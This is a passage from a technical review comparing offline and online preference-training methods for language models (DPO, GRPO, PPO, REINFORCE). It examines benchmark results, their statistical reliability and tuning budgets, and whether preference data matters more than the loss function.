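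Semi-online DPO kept most of the gain. Updating the generating model only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, slightly more than updating it at every step. Updating less often is also more efficient because developers can generate a large batch of responses in parallel between updates.

Lanchantin and colleagues fixed DPO's reference model in some runs and updated it in others, so the age of the responses was not the only difference between runs. For chat, they kept the checkpoint with the best score on held-out prompts, so the methods may have trained for different numbers of steps. For the mathematics scores, they generated answers with 50 seeds but did not repeat the training. Variation of a few points between training runs could change the ranking of the online methods, but would be unlikely to eliminate a 12-point lead over offline DPO.

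Developers of open models now run such comparisons too. The appendix of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers sweeps over the learning rate, beta and batch size for offline, length-normalised and online DPO, and ways of combining offline and online training.

### Seventeen algorithms with equal tuning budgets

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison by number of runs, matched the number of tuning trials across algorithms. It reports testing 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, which took over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. The runs fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers. Summarisation was tested twice, once with a learned reward model and once with a reward rule based on word overlap and length.

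Spangher and colleagues chose three hyperparameters for each algorithm and tried three values of each, or 27 combinations per task. The three always included the learning rate and the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. These grids account for only about 1,400 runs, and they do not explain the rest. The introduction gives the number of algorithms as 16, but the table of win rates has 18.

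They name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as the consistent leaders. REINFORCE is an older and simpler relative of PPO that weights each response by its reward, usually after subtracting a baseline such as the expected reward. Best-of-N samples several responses and trains the model to imitate the best. These are win rates against the SFT model for nine of the methods, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as judge:

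| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

DPO's high rank is not evidence about offline DPO, because this implementation collects new preferences during training. The result is closer to Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that online DPO and GRPO perform similarly. The win rates also don't support calling IPO a consistent leader, since its 51% on the second task is indistinguishable from no improvement over the SFT model and ranks 13th of 18.

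Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so a score of 69% has a standard error of 3.3 points. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries is less than two standard errors, even if their scores are correlated at 0.5. The judge is also a source of doubt because it is only about 70% accurate. If it erred at random on 30% of pairs, a model that always gave the better answer would win only 70% of the time, yet GRPO's measured rate is 75%. The excess could be chance, but the judge's errors may also favour the trained models, whose reward model belongs to the same Gemma family as the judge.

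PPO's weak result may reflect which hyperparameters were tuned. The grid covered the learning rate, the drift penalty and the sampling temperature, but not batch size, advantage normalisation or updates to the reference model. Changing those three raised PPO's score by 26 points in Xu and colleagues' programming experiment. Giving each method the same number of trials therefore does not make the comparison fair if the trials vary settings that matter more for one method than for another.

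The grid should also have included lower learning rates. DPO, GRPO and both versions of REINFORCE did best at the lowest rate tested on every task, so all of them might improve below it. The best value for DPO's third hyperparameter was zero on both summarisation tasks, but a beta of zero would make the standard DPO loss constant, and the model could not learn. The parameter must therefore mean something different here, so its tuned values are unsuitable for an ordinary DPO trainer.

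### A nine-point lead on school mathematics

Li's comparison of post-training methods, whose offline results appear above, also includes three online losses. The best of them, a version of GRPO called SGRPO, reached 58.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 49.1% for DPO. SGRPO's three runs scored between 57.5% and 58.6%, and no repaired DPO run exceeded 49.6%, so seed noise does not explain the 8.9-point difference.

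Online training's lead shrinks to 3.6 points when the baseline is SFT on the same problems, which scored 54.4% and is a stronger offline baseline than DPO. The other two online losses did far worse than DPO, at 39.6% and 5.2%, though both scores come from checkpoints saved after the first pass over the data. Li puts the effect of online training at about 9 points, but the choice among online losses made a much larger difference in this experiment.

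SGRPO took 84 minutes on two GPUs, while SFT took 14 minutes and DPO took 20, each on one GPU. SGRPO therefore took six times as long as SFT and used about 12 times as many GPU-hours. Li could have trained DPO at eight different settings with the GPU time of one SGRPO run. DPO ran at a default beta of 0.1, so trying other settings might have closed some of the gap.

The gain did not carry over to harder problems. On MATH, SGRPO scored 26.58% and DPO 26.50%, a difference of four problems in 5,000. At half a billion parameters, SGRPO trailed DPO by 1.5 points even on GSM8K, and took about 46 times as long. Li suggests that the larger model benefits because it already produces enough correct solutions to learn from. This is consistent with GRPO, which gets no training signal from problems that the model always gets wrong. The explanation would predict a further advantage at 3 and 7 billion parameters,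 but there were no online runs at those sizes.

### When offline DPO comes out ahead

Two 2026 papers on smaller languages found the opposite. In *CroCo* (2026), which tests a 9-billion-parameter model on Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the average by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this to online training letting the model exploit the reward model's mistakes, whereas a fixed dataset limits the damage. This cannot be true of every external reward model, since Lanchantin and colleagues used one and online DPO did much better. A reward model may be less reliable in Danish than in English, but the comparison does not test this.

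*SAGA* (2026) reports a larger difference for Icelandic. Its method, Δ-DPO, samples 16 responses to each prompt, scores them with a grammar parser and trains once on selected pairs. This took about 0.2 hours and gave a parse score of 0.77 on new prompts. GRPO and another online method took 4.8 hours and scored 0.61 to 0.62 on new prompts, down from about 0.67 in training.

The result shows that extra computing time does not guarantee a better model. However, Δ-DPO is the paper's own method, and the parser supplied both the training signal and the final score. Δ-DPO also has two features of online training, because it learns from responses that the starting model generated and the parser scored, but it does not repeatedly update the model that generates them.

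### Does the dataset matter more than the loss?

Changing the preference data can affect DPO's score more than switching to PPO does. Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The datasets differ greatly in size, but scores still varied by 4.3 points across the four that they cut to 60,908 pairs for the PPO comparison. Picking the better response by averaging UltraFeedback's separate ratings, instead of using its single overall rating, raised DPO's score by 0.7 points, as much as PPO's average lead over DPO.

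Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained models with DPO on five public datasets and held the training settings fixed. They then built a sixth, UltraMix, by selecting pairs from the other five. The scores average 14 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mixture (a dataset, not the loss) | 52.09 | 58.52 |
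| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Among the five original datasets, the best and worst differ by 3.8 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. TuluDPO ranked first among them on all eight models tested, which is far more consistent than the ranking of any offline loss. Its size may explain part of this advantage, since it is much larger than HelpSteer and the experiment did not equalise the number of pairs.

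UltraMix beats TuluDPO by 2.1 to 2.5 points with 30% fewer pairs, so size cannot explain its lead. But Djuhera and colleagues revised the mixture twice after seeing where it scored poorly, first adding mathematics and code, then instruction-following prompts. They report the final version's scores on the same benchmarks, so the lead is probably somewhat inflated.

These experiments hold the loss fixed, so comparing the effects of data and loss requires results from other studies. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B's score varied by 5.5 points across the five datasets. The chat version's score varied by 4.0 to 5.6 points across Li's four preference losses, depending on how the answers were read. Data and loss therefore matter about equally on this one test. The clearest evidence for the importance of data still comes from Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 experiments, where better-ranked pairs raised DPO's score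 by more than SimPO's original lead.

Online training also changes the dataset. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, offline and online DPO used the same loss, and the 22 to 30 point gap between them on AlpacaEval 2 came mainly from which version of the model had written the responses. GRPO used a different loss on equally recent responses and scored 5 to 8 points lower than online DPO.
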